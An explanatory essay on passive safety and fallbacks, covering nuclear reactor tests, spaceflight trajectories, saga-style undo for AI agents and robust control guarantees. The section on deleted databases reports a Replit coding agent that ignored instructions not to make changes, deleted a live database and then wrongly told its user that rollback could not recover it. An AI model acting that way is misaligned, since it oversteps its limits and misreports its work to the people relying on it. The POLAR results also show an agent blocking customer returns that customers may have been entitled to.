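The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had several backups for its cooling when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The reactors shut down automatically. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's owner, the earthquake cut off all outside power, but the emergency diesel generators started and cooling continued. Then a tsunami reached the generators, seawater pumps and batteries, which all worked in different ways. The generators and pumps flooded, and the batteries flooded or ran down, so the control room lost its instruments as well. Fuel melted in three reactors.

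Unit 1, one of the three reactors, had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam rose into a tank of water, condensed and flowed back by gravity, but the system's valves needed power. Operators had closed one shortly before the tsunami to stop the reactor from cooling too fast, and the flood then cut the power to the valves and to the lights that showed their positions. The loss of control power also triggered a signal for other valves to close, a precaution against a burst pipe. For hours, managers at the site believed the system was still working.

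### Degrees of passivity

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) classes a safety system as passive if it supplies for itself the signal that starts it, the force that moves it into its safety state, and the means of continuing to work there. The agency distinguishes four categories of passivity.

| Category | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
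| A | Nothing | Heat conducted out through solid walls |
| B | Fluid only | Water that circulates because it is hot |
| C | Fluid and mechanical parts | A valve that opens under the pressure of the fluid |
| D | As above, after an outside signal | Water that drains by gravity once a battery opens a valve |

Unit 1's condenser resembled category D because it ran by itself only while its valves were open. The IAEA also notes that "fail-safe" is meaningful only for a stated failure. Valves that close when they lose power are fail-safe if a pipe bursts, but in a blackout they shut off the cooling.

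A higher category is not always better. Passive parts can still break or be sabotaged, and an active system gives operators finer control, which may help during an accident.

### The EBR-II tests

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, produced up to 62.5 MW of heat in a core immersed in a pool of liquid sodium. On 3 April 1986, engineers twice cut off its cooling at or near full power, and both times the reactor shut itself down without using its control rods. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) explains how the reactor did this.

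In the first test, the engineers switched off the coolant pumps, as a blackout would, and bypassed the emergency shutdown that low flow normally triggers. The pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds. As the sodium in the core heated up, the core expanded and more neutrons escaped, so the chain reaction died away. Temperatures peaked, then fell back towards their normal level as the sodium began to circulate by itself. The fuel was undamaged. The worst-case prediction for its metal casing had been 802 °C, above the usual limit of 715 °C, so the team had already measured how long the fuel could survive by running a test assembly hot until it failed.

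The second test stopped the flow that carried heat from EBR-II's sodium pool to the steam plant. Engineers measure reactivity, the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink, in dollars. When the reactor's power falls from full to zero, the core's lower temperature adds 0.30 dollars. Each 1 °C rise in the temperature of the incoming sodium removes about 0.0072 dollars. The two effects should therefore balance, and the reactor shut down, after the sodium warms by 0.30/0.0072, or about 42 °C. In the test, the power reached zero at roughly that point.

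How far the sodium must warm to stop the reaction depends on the fuel. EBR-II's metal fuel conducted heat well, so it ran only a little hotter than the sodium and added little reactivity as it cooled. Oxide fuel runs much hotter inside and adds more reactivity as it cools, so the sodium would have to warm further. Planchon and colleagues expect a much less favourable response from a reactor with oxide fuel.

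Even in EBR-II, the natural shutdown had limits. During the loss-of-flow test, the team kept a separate emergency shutdown armed, triggered by high core temperature. They also disconnected the control rod motors, because withdrawing a rod would easily have overpowered the natural feedback. The protection depended partly on the energy stored in the spinning machinery, which let the pumps slow gradually. With a 300-second coastdown, the worst-case predicted temperature was 672 °C instead of 802 °C. If the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed its emergency shutdown.

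The EBR-II tests covered only the loss of cooling, not a surge in power like the one that began the Chernobyl disaster three weeks later. The US Department of Energy nevertheless likens the conditions in the tests to those that led to Chernobyl.

### Gas-cooled reactors in China and Japan

The HTR-PM plant in Shandong, China, has two reactors that each produce up to 250 MW of heat. Their fuel consists of tiny coated grains of uranium inside graphite balls, and helium carries the heat away. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives the power density as 3.2 MW per cubic metre, about one-thirtieth that of an ordinary reactor. At this density, decay heat can escape through the reactor vessel fast enough to keep the fuel below 1,620 °C, and the coatings have been shown to hold in radioactive material up to that temperature.

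Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature* that the heat then crosses to water pipes around the vessel, mostly by radiation. The warm water rises to a cooling tower, gives up its heat to the air and sinks back. Each reactor has three sets of pipes, and any two can remove the required 1.2 MW. An hour after shutdown, a 250 MW reactor still produces about 5 MW, so the core and its graphite have to absorb most of the heat at first.

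In August and September 2023, engineers tested one reactor at a time at 200 MW by cutting the power to its helium circulator and water pump. Duckett, in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, reports that they monitored temperatures for 50 hours, and that these peaked at about 900 °C, then fell and levelled off.

These tests were less severe than the headlines suggested. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, from the German nuclear safety organization GRS, notes that the control rods dropped as usual and the operators controlled the helium pressure. The tests therefore demonstrated the removal of decay heat but not a shutdown without rods. They also did not cover a burst pipe. In calculations for that accident, the fuel temperature peaks at about 1,480 °C after some 30 hours, below the limit but much closer to it than in the tests.

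On 27 March 2024, engineers in Japan ran the HTTR research reactor at its full 30 MW, stopped all its helium circulators and prevented the control rods from entering. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025), the power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes. It rose again about 14 hours later, because the core had cooled and the xenon in it, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. The power then settled at about 1.2%, or 0.36 MW, leaving the reactor in a stable, safe state but not shut down.

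The HTTR also had some active cooling, since pumps circulate the water that cools the outside of its vessel, as Xu and colleagues note. JAEA's *Results of safety demonstration tests* shows that this system kept running during the full-power test. A 2022 test also stopped this system, but with the reactor at only 9 MW.

### Grace periods and "walk-away safe"

Many passive systems work only for a limited time, called the grace period. The AP1000, a reactor in service in China and the United States, has a grace period of 72 hours. Water from a tank above the steel containment vessel drains over it by gravity and carries heat away as it evaporates. After three days the tank is empty, but the reactor still produces roughly 15 MW of heat, enough to boil more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. The plant keeps equipment on site to pump in water for another four days. After that, cooling depends on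 whether people can bring in supplies by road.

The HTR-PM has no such deadline, because its cooling tower uses the surrounding air. But Xu and colleagues calculate that in cold weather the water can freeze and crack the pipes, so staff may have to take one or all three sets out of service. Hermes, a test reactor that Kairos Power is building in the United States, relies on stored water. *Technical Overview of Recent Developments in Small Modular Reactors* (2025) states that at least three of its four tanks must work during an accident.

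People in the industry sometimes call a reactor "walk-away safe". IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, defines the term as relying entirely on passive systems for an indefinite time, with no operator action. It advises against using the term because it could suggest that the staff would leave during an accident. The agency's 1991 document had already recommended stating the length of the grace period instead.

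US rules use narrower terms. Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*, report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released its Part 53 rule for advanced reactors in March. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires a plant in this class to show that it meets the safety criteria without human action and that no credible human error can disable the features it depends on. The second condition matters because a plant that needs no operators in an accident may still have operators who can close the wrong valve.

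A further proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) calls a plant "operator-independent" if nobody has to act to keep the radiation dose outside it below 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in an accident. Such a plant would still have trained operators, but its owner could qualify them without individual NRC licences.

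### Coasting back from the Moon

On a free-return trajectory, the Moon's gravity swings a spacecraft around and sends it back to Earth with its engines off. Apollo 8, 10 and 11 flew out this way, so the crew would have come home if the main engine had failed to put them into lunar orbit. But a free return restricts where and when a spacecraft can arrive. From Apollo 12 onwards, missions flew to the Moon on other paths, which allowed a wider choice of landing sites and lighting, but the crew needed a working engine to get home.

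Apollo 13 began on a free-return trajectory in April 1970 and left it with an engine burn about 31 hours after launch. A day later, an oxygen tank exploded. The crew no longer trusted the main engine, so they fired the lander's engine for about half a minute to get back onto a free return. Without that burn, they would have swung past Earth without entering the atmosphere. Even on the new path, they needed two small corrections to enter the atmosphere at the right angle, and the lander had to supply air and power for most of the way.

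### Missing a space station

A spacecraft can approach a station from below on a path that misses it if the thrusters fail. A craft held directly beneath the station goes around the Earth in the same time but on a smaller circle, which makes it too slow to stay in orbit at its own height. If its thrusters stop, it drops, speeds up and pulls ahead. The standard equations for motion near a circular orbit give its vertical distance below the station after time t as

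d(4 − 3 cos nt),

where d is the distance when the thrusters failed and n is 2π divided by the orbital period. This is never less than d. From 200 m below, the craft moves about 7.5 km ahead of the station in one orbit.

A craft climbing towards the station rises a little further before it drops. It stays below the station if its speed is less than √7·n·d, which for the International Space Station is about 0.003 m/s for each metre of distance. At 200 m, it can climb at up to 0.6 m/s. At 0.1 m/s, it loses this protection about 33 m from the station. Docking requires contact, so no approach can stay passively safe to the end. Over the last stretch, the craft depends on its thrusters and on moving slowly enough for a bump to do little damage.

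### Hazards that inaction does not cover

Passive safety covers only the hazards that the designers considered. For example, the IAEA says that a plant containing nothing that can burn is inherently safe against fire, but not necessarily against other hazards. In the HTR-PM, water leaking from the steam generator into the core would speed up the chain reaction and corrode the graphite. GRS adds that air could seriously damage the core if it entered through two leaks at once, though this is unlikely. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and gave operators a way to isolate it, so part of the protection against water is active.

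A passive design can also be expensive. The HTR-PM's low power density means a larger reactor for the same output, and Chinese researchers quoted in Power Magazine say its electricity costs about 20% more than electricity from ordinary reactors.

Some systems have no passively safe state within reach. An aircraft in flight needs fuel to stay up, and even a loiter circle needs a pilot or an autopilot, so doing nothing is safe only after landing. When the Air Transat A330 ran out of fuel, a small turbine dropped into the airstream and used energy from the glide to power the essential controls, but the pilots still had to fly the aircraft to a runway. For an AI agent, by contrast, the safety of a pause depends on what it has left unfinished.

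## Undoing steps in software: sagas, compensation and rollback

A program that stops halfway through booking a trip may leave the customer with a flight but no hotel. Once software has changed something outside itself, stopping is often a poor fallback, and the program has to either finish the task or undo what it has done.

### Restoring a state or offsetting an action

Rollback restores a saved earlier state, while compensation is a new action that offsets the unwanted one. Suppose a program wrongly credits $500 to an account holding $100, and the customer then deposits $50. Restoring the saved balance of $100 would remove the error but also lose the customer's $50. Subtracting $500 would leave the correct balance of $150.

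Rollback therefore suits data that nobody else has changed since the copy was made, such as an agent's own draft of a file. Compensation also works on shared data, but someone has to define the right offsetting action for each kind of step.

Databases use rollback for short tasks. They group operations into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Until the transaction commits, which makes its changes permanent, the database can cancel all of them and normally hides them from other users. To do this, it may have to make others wait for the same records, which is acceptable for a few milliseconds but not for an hour. Rollback also cannot span an airline, a hotel and a railway, because no single database covers all three.

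### How a saga works

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for tasks that are too long for one transaction. A saga splits the task into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which is a transaction that commits by itself. Every step except the last has a compensation, C1 to Cn−1. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, give a formal definition and prove that a saga can end in only two ways. If all goes well, the program runs

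T1, T2, …, Tn.

If the saga fails after step k has committed, the program runs

T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1.

This second sequence is called backward recovery. The compensations run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A program that opened an account and then paid money into it has to withdraw the money before it can close the account. The step that failed needs no compensation, since the database rolls it back. The last step needs none either, because the saga is complete once that step commits.

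With forward recovery, the program tries to finish the task instead. It records its progress at a savepoint and restarts from there after a failure. For example, if it made a savepoint after T2 and crashed during T4, it compensates T3, reloads its working data and runs T3 and T4 again. A program that makes a savepoint after every step needs no compensations, provided that each remaining step will eventually succeed. That assumption is reasonable after a power cut, but not when a step fails because the train it is trying to book is full.

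### A trip that fails at the third step

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. Suppose the first flight costs $700 with a $100 cancellation fee, the Berlin hotel has free cancellation, and the train turns out to be full.

1. T1 books the flight, and the program saves the confirmation number.
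2. T2 books the Berlin hotel, and the program saves that number too.
3. T3 fails, so the customer has no train ticket and has paid nothing for one.
4. C2 cancels the hotel.
5. C1 cancels the flight, and the airline refunds $600.

The customer has no unwanted bookings but is $100 poorer, a loss that compensation allows.

To cancel the bookings, the program needs the confirmation numbers and the cancellation terms. Chang and Geng store these outside the language model that plans the trip, because a model can lose track of details in a long conversation.

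Cancelling everything may also be the wrong response, since taking a bus to Cologne would avoid the fee and keep the holiday. In the original saga, one failed step aborts the whole task. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham describe variants in which the program can try an alternative step or skip one that is not vital, such as buying a museum ticket.

### Where the guarantee ends

Each step of a saga commits before the saga finishes, so other people can see and use the step's results. In the bank example, the customer might see a balance of $600 after the mistaken credit and withdraw $550. The compensation then subtracts $500, as its programmer intended, but this leaves the account at −$450 and the bank has to recover money from the customer.

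Compensations can also fail. If each of ten cancellations works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten work only about 90% of the time. The program can retry a failed compensation, so each one should be safe to repeat. "Cancel booking 4127" is safe, but "refund $600" may pay twice unless each request carries an identifier that lets the bank recognize a duplicate. If the retries keep failing, a person has to take over.

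Sometimes a program cannot determine whether there is anything to undo. If the connection drops just after it sends a payment, paying again may charge the customer twice, and requesting a refund may return money that was never taken. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental runtime for AI agents that records each external action before attempting it. If the runtime crashes before receiving the result, it marks the outcome as unknown. It then requests a receipt from the outside service, if the service supports this, and does not blindly repeat the action.

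Some steps, such as sending an email that someone has since read, cannot be undone. A company that leaks a password can change it, which stops further logins but does not retrieve anything an intruder has copied. Restoring the database to its state before the leak would not help either, because the copy is on someone else's computer.

### Putting the irreversible step late

An irreversible step should come as late as the task allows, because it stays in place if any later step fails. Steps that are expensive to cancel should also come late. Suppose a flight has a 5% chance of being unavailable and a $100 cancellation fee, while a train has a 20% chance of being unavailable and a $5 fee. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.20 × $100 = $19 if the flight is booked first, and 0.80 × 0.05 × $5 = $0.20 if the train is booked first.

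If failures are independent and the steps can run in any order, the expected cost is lowest when the program runs them in increasing order of

c(1 − p)/p,

where p is the chance that the step fails and c is the cost of cancelling it. As c grows without limit, the step moves to the end.

Steps often depend on each other. Hotel dates depend on the flight, so Chang and Geng have the program book flights before it finalizes hotels. A temporary hold can avoid this constraint, for example if the airline reserves a seat for a day without payment. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham describe a similar method for databases, in which an irreversible step finishes its work but commits only when the whole saga does. An agent can likewise draft an email early and send it last.

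The original saga has room for one irreversible step, since its last step has no compensation. If a task has several, the first of them is a point of no return, after which the program can only go forward. Before it runs that step, three things should be true:

- Every earlier step has succeeded, and its result is still valid. A seat reserved for a day may have lapsed while the program waited for approval.
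- The program can repeat every later step until it succeeds. A shop that announces a sale by email and then changes its prices can keep retrying the price change. A shop that announces a sale and then looks for stock may not find any.
- Someone or something has checked the details that nobody can correct afterwards, such as the recipient of a message.

### Four ways to give an AI agent an undo

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance, but many AI agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, point out that a developer writing recovery code by hand for such an agent would have to anticipate every path it could take. Their system, RAC, adds a log to an existing agent to record every call the agent makes to a tool, meaning an outside program such as a booking service. If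 the task fails, RAC uses the log to reverse the calls.

SagaLLM instead prepares a complete plan with its compensations before the first booking. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken so it can reverse them. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks an action if it finds no acceptable way to reverse it.

| System | Source of the undo action | When the system looks for it |
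|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, as it builds the workflow | Before the first step |
| STRATUS | An "undo agent" with a stack of past actions | After a group of changes, if the service is worse |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's own description or, failing both, a language model | After a step has failed and retries and alternatives have not helped |
| POLAR | A person, in a hand-written description of each tool | Before each call that changes data |

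Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four scheduling problems. In one, a driver called Pat collects friends from an airport before a wedding, and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times nearby. When the language model DeepSeek R1 replanned, it sent Pat to the airport at about 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent record of completed actions, which should prevent this mistake.

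The tests are weak evidence that SagaLLM can undo anything, because they involved revising schedules rather than cancelling real or simulated bookings. Chang and Geng report no success rates. They say only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but the schedule they print from GPT-o1 also gets everyone to the wedding on time. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

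Kang and colleagues report that STRATUS measures how severe a service's problems are after a group of changes, then keeps or reverses the changes depending on the result. They reported a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two sets of cloud repair problems. The method suits faults that show up at once, such as a website that stops responding, but it may miss harm that the measure does not cover. Deleting a backup, for instance, causes no outage until someone needs the backup.

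Perera and colleagues built a harder test of undoing called the "Grand Rollback". An agent has to book flights for three people one at a time, but the third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while an ordinary agent failed every time, even when given instructions on how to recover. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs.

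Three runs are too few to rank the systems. Perera and colleagues also could not get the published SagaLLM code to work, so they tested a version they had modified. In these runs, RAC relied on a language model to find the cancelling tool and the information that tool needed. Hand-written pairs of actions and compensations might have worked better, but Perera and colleagues did not report the Grand Rollback with them. Even so, every system failed at least once on a task that needs only two cancellations. An approver should not assume that an agent can undo its work just because its software has an undo feature.

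RAC also has a dangerous default. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC would treat it as harmless too. A safer default would be to list the harmless tools and treat any other tool without a compensation as irreversible, although somebody would have to maintain the list.

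POLAR uses this stricter approach. A person describes in advance how to reverse each tool's effects, with a score between 0 and 1 for each reversing step. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensation with some loss scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, but the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on shop tasks. With gpt-oss-120B, POLAR most often blocked returns of delivered goods, which customers may have been entitled to request.

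The gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of reversal except exact inverses. The airline tools had no exact inverses, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, versus 0.080 with the full system, which suggests that a weak agent may do better just by acting less. Kang and colleagues also caution that the task score does not measure harm prevented, and POLAR never runs the reversing steps to see whether they work.

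### Sorting actions before approval

Few researchers have built undo for agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on such agents and related methods. Only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism, whereas 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include three abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. The last is the rarest, although it matters most to other people. The survey covers research papers, so commercial products may do better or worse.

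If many actions cannot be undone, an approver needs to know which ones before the agent starts. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that an organization class each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable when it writes its rules. The rules would attach a compensation to each action that changes something, and an agent would need explicit authorization for a non-compensable action. Tallam tested the decision-making part of the system but not the whole system with a working agent.

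The class of an action can depend on its details and on the time. A hotel booking is compensable until the free cancellation period ends, and only partially after that. Deleting a file is compensable if a backup contains the latest version. A label assigned to the tool in advance can't reflect these differences, so the program also has to check the current state. POLAR can do this to a limited extent, because some of its reversals count only while a stated condition holds.

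Saving the agent's own state before each risky action also adds overhead, which Tallam notes grows with the amount of information the agent is working with. If several agents change the same records, reversing one agent's work may disturb another's. An organization can reduce both problems by giving each agent a separate copy and merging the changes after review. This protects files and test databases but not messages or payments.

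### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. Despite instructions not to make changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that a rollback could not recover the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

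Lemkin was able to restore the data, but he didn't know that the restore would work until he needed it. If he had relied on the agent's answer, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or abandoned it. An agent's statement about whether a step is reversible is therefore poor evidence either way. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the data without relying on the agent to follow instructions.

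In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using another coding agent, Claude Code, on the cloud infrastructure that also ran his course website, DataTalks.Club. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a record of what exists. That record included the live course site, so a command meant to clean up unwanted resources deleted the site's database and its automatic backups, which held about two and a half years of students' work.

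Grigorev had backups, but the command that destroyed the data could destroy them too. This arrangement did not meet Sha's condition for the Simplex architecture, that a fault in the complex component must not be able to damage the fallback. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the database about a day later, but he could not have counted on this beforehand. Afterwards he kept backups outside Terraform's control and set up regular test restores. Before the next risky command, an approver can check when the last successful test restore took place, how long it took and how recent the recovered data were.

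## Showing that a fallback exists when the model may be wrong

A test restore shows that a backup works by using it. Nobody can test a car's emergency stop like this before every segment, so the planner relies on a proof, and every such proof is about a model. Derajić, for instance, calls a collision unavoidable only "under the assumed models". The model can be wrong in four ways:

- **The dynamics.** The car may brake less strongly than the planner expects.
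- **The sensed state.** In the Cruise crash, the software registered a side impact when a person was under the car.
- **The behaviour of others.** A driver may run a red light.
- **The list of hazards.** The Air Transat fuel plan did not allow for a leak.

Most of the mathematical remedies address the dynamics. Schoellig and colleagues describe how to include a model's error in the analysis, either as a disturbance with a known bound or as a probability distribution.

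### Planning for the worst case within a bound

Suppose the example car's brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², depending on the load and the road surface. From 20 m/s, the car needs between 40 and 50 m to stop. The control invariant set used so far, d ≥ v²/10, is based on the best case, 5 m/s². If the car starts braking 40 m from the wall and gets only 4 m/s², it hits the wall at 8.9 m/s.

From any state in a robust control invariant set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set despite any error within its bound. For the car, the states with d ≥ v²/8 form such a set. Under full braking at rate b, the gap d shrinks at rate v and v²/8 shrinks at rate vb/4, so the inequality continues to hold if b is at least 4 m/s². Measurement errors increase the required gap. If the speed reading may be 0.5 m/s too low and the gap reading 1 m too high, the car needs a measured gap of 53.5 m at a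 measured speed of 20 m/s.

Constraint tightening reaches the same result with a single model and stricter limits. Suppose the planner assumes braking at 4.5 m/s², with an error of up to 0.5 m/s² either way. After t seconds of braking, the real car may be 0.25t² metres ahead of the prediction, so the planner must keep the predicted car at least that far from the wall. The predicted car stops after 4.4 seconds and 44.4 m. By then, the real car may be 4.9 m further on and still moving at 2.2 m/s, so it would need another 0.6 m to stop, again giving a total of 50 m.

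The guarantee holds only within the bound. If wet leaves limit braking to 3 m/s², a car that starts to brake 50 m from the wall hits it at 10 m/s. Extending the bound to cover ice, at perhaps 1 m/s², would make the car plan for a stopping distance of 200 m even on dry days. A practical car therefore has to recognize ice and change the bound, which makes the guarantee depend on its sensors.

Random errors allow a smaller margin, because the worst case seldom happens. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, calculate how far the real path is likely to stray from the noise-free one over a fixed period. They shrink the safe set by this distance and keep the noise-free path inside what remains. The real path then stays safe for the whole period with a chosen probability, such as 99.99%, whereas many earlier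 methods guaranteed a probability only for each moment separately. A system with a 99.9% chance of being safe at each of 1,000 independent steps stays safe through all of them only about 37% of the time.

The proof by Liu and colleagues makes three assumptions. First, there is a known limit on how fast two nearby states can move apart under the same action. Second, the disturbances average zero, and large ones are very rare. Third, a plan and a terminal set exist that fit inside the smaller safe set. Because the second assumption almost rules out large disturbances, cutting the permitted failure probability from 1% to 0.01% increases the margin by at most 41%. Worn brakes violate this assumption because they weaken every stop, so their effect does not average zero.

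### Learning the error from data

A car that measures its own braking can narrow the bound. If the data show that the brakes deliver between 4.6 and 4.8 m/s², the worst stopping distance falls from 50 m to 43.5 m. Such a bound is difficult to prove from a limited number of noisy measurements.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, start with an approximate model and learn its error with a Gaussian process. This statistical method gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every combination z of state and action. The uncertainty is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere. If g is the model's true error, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

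|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z)

for every z at once. The factor β depends on the noise, the amount of data and how complicated g may be. The planner uses this bound as follows:

1. It takes the measured state and a proposed action, and computes a region that contains every possible next state.
2. It repeats the calculation from the whole of that region for each later action. The region usually grows.
3. It accepts the plan only if every region is within the limits and the last one lies inside a known safe region.

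The system can therefore leave the safe region to collect data while it keeps a way back.

The proof requires a safe region and a controller that keeps the system there despite the model's error. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that these are difficult to find for general systems. The proof also requires a bound B on the norm of g, a measure of its complexity. Newer methods rely on similar assumptions. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) guarantees safe exploration with probability at least 1 − δ, but the system must start in a known safe set. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires a known B, and notes that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown dynamics.

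An exact Gaussian process becomes slow with a lot of data. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, replace it with a sum of sine and cosine waves and extend the bound to cover the approximation error. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, which stayed within its limits in the runs they plot. They set δ to 0.05 for each state variable, and the pendulum has two, so the proved probability of staying safe is 90%.

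The test conditions were also favourable. The planner's value for the pendulum's mass was less than 1% too low, although its model was also simplified and linear. Jagdt and colleagues estimated B from noise-free samples of the model's error, which an engineer with a real machine would not have.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider B the main obstacle in a related task, tuning a controller by trying out settings on a running machine. They argue that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable B from what they usually know about a machine. In their numerical experiments, values that were too low led to significant safety violations. They also found that most implementations replace β with a constant such as 2, which removes the guarantee. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer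 paper behind this work, an algorithm given a huge B may find nothing new that it can prove safe and get stuck.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B from data, with a proof of safety. Fiedler and colleagues instead avoid B with a method that needs only limits on the noise and on how quickly the unknown function can change, which an engineer may be able to work out from physics or a detailed simulation. These assumptions can still be wrong, but an engineer can judge whether they are plausible.

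A learned model can also be wrong during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports no safety violations at the end of training in ten simulated tasks, with proved lower bounds of 0.90 to 0.99 on the probability of safety. Some violations occurred earlier in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. The proof assumes accurate estimates, so it did not cover that period. In the hardest task, a hopping robot stayed safe because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step and left the backup in control.

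### Simulating the backup thousands of times

Model predictive shielding simulates the backup once, which is enough if the model is exact. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) simulate it K times with different random disturbances. The shield accepts the planner's action only if the backup reaches the terminal safe set in all K simulations.

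Suppose a backup that fails more often than a rate ε should have at most a probability δ of passing. A backup that fails at exactly the rate ε passes all K simulations with probability (1 − ε)^K, so the shield needs

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, K is 2,995. The method assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the disturbances have a known distribution and maximum size.

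These values apply to one step. To cover an unlimited number of steps, Bastani and colleagues reduce ε and δ at each step so that their sums stay fixed, but by the hundredth step the formula requires about 200 million simulations. They therefore expect practical systems to keep ε and δ constant and accept a guarantee for each step instead of the whole run.

A stated probability may refer to something other than safety. The sampling-based filter of Park and colleagues also has a probabilistic guarantee, but that guarantee limits unnecessary interventions. The filter's safety proof assumes an exact model with no random disturbances.

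### When the surroundings change

A terminal safe set protects a system indefinitely only if the set stays safe. If a car plans to stop in a clear stretch of road and a van then pulls into that stretch, the fallback no longer works, even though the proof was correct for the road as the car first sensed it.

In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim and colleagues describe a robot that builds a new safe set each time its sensors update. Newly visible free space can enlarge the set, but a newly detected obstacle can remove places the robot was relying on. They conclude that guarantees for all future time generally need strong assumptions about how the surroundings will change. Their filter instead checks whether some maneuver keeps the robot within the currently perceived safe set for the next T seconds. It repeats the check after every update, but nothing ensures that the next check will succeed. Safety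 during those T seconds also depends on the perceived safe set being correct, and they leave the design of the perception system to others.

The horizon T must still be longer than the maneuver takes, and uncertainty about the brakes increases the time to allow for. From 20 m/s, stopping takes four seconds at 5 m/s² and five seconds at 4 m/s², so a 4.5-second horizon covers only the first stop.

A guarantee can last indefinitely if the planner's initial assumptions about its surroundings are pessimistic enough. If a car treats everything beyond its view as a wall, seeing further can only reveal more free space. The planner needs a similar assumption about moving road users, such as Pek and Althoff's prediction of every legal movement. The guarantee lasts as long as the assumption holds.

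Another option is to limit how quickly the forecast may change. In *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden (2019) study controllers that receive forecasts of disturbances such as wind gusts. They show that even a constant disturbance can stop a terminal set from being control invariant. In the one-number system from the section on predictive control, the terminal set runs from −2 to 2 and an action can shift the state by at most 1. If a disturbance also pushes the state up by 1.5 at every step, the best action at x = 2 leads to 2.5, outside the set.

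Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden move the terminal set to allow for the forecast disturbance. They prove that the controller will keep finding feasible plans if the forecast changes by no more than a fixed amount between steps. This guarantee may suit wind that the controller can measure in advance, but it would not cover a van that appears from behind a truck.

### What trials without a failure can show

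Real trials don't depend on a model that may be wrong, since they use the actual brakes on an actual road. The formula for the number of simulations also applies to them. If a fallback has worked in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 4,700 trials.

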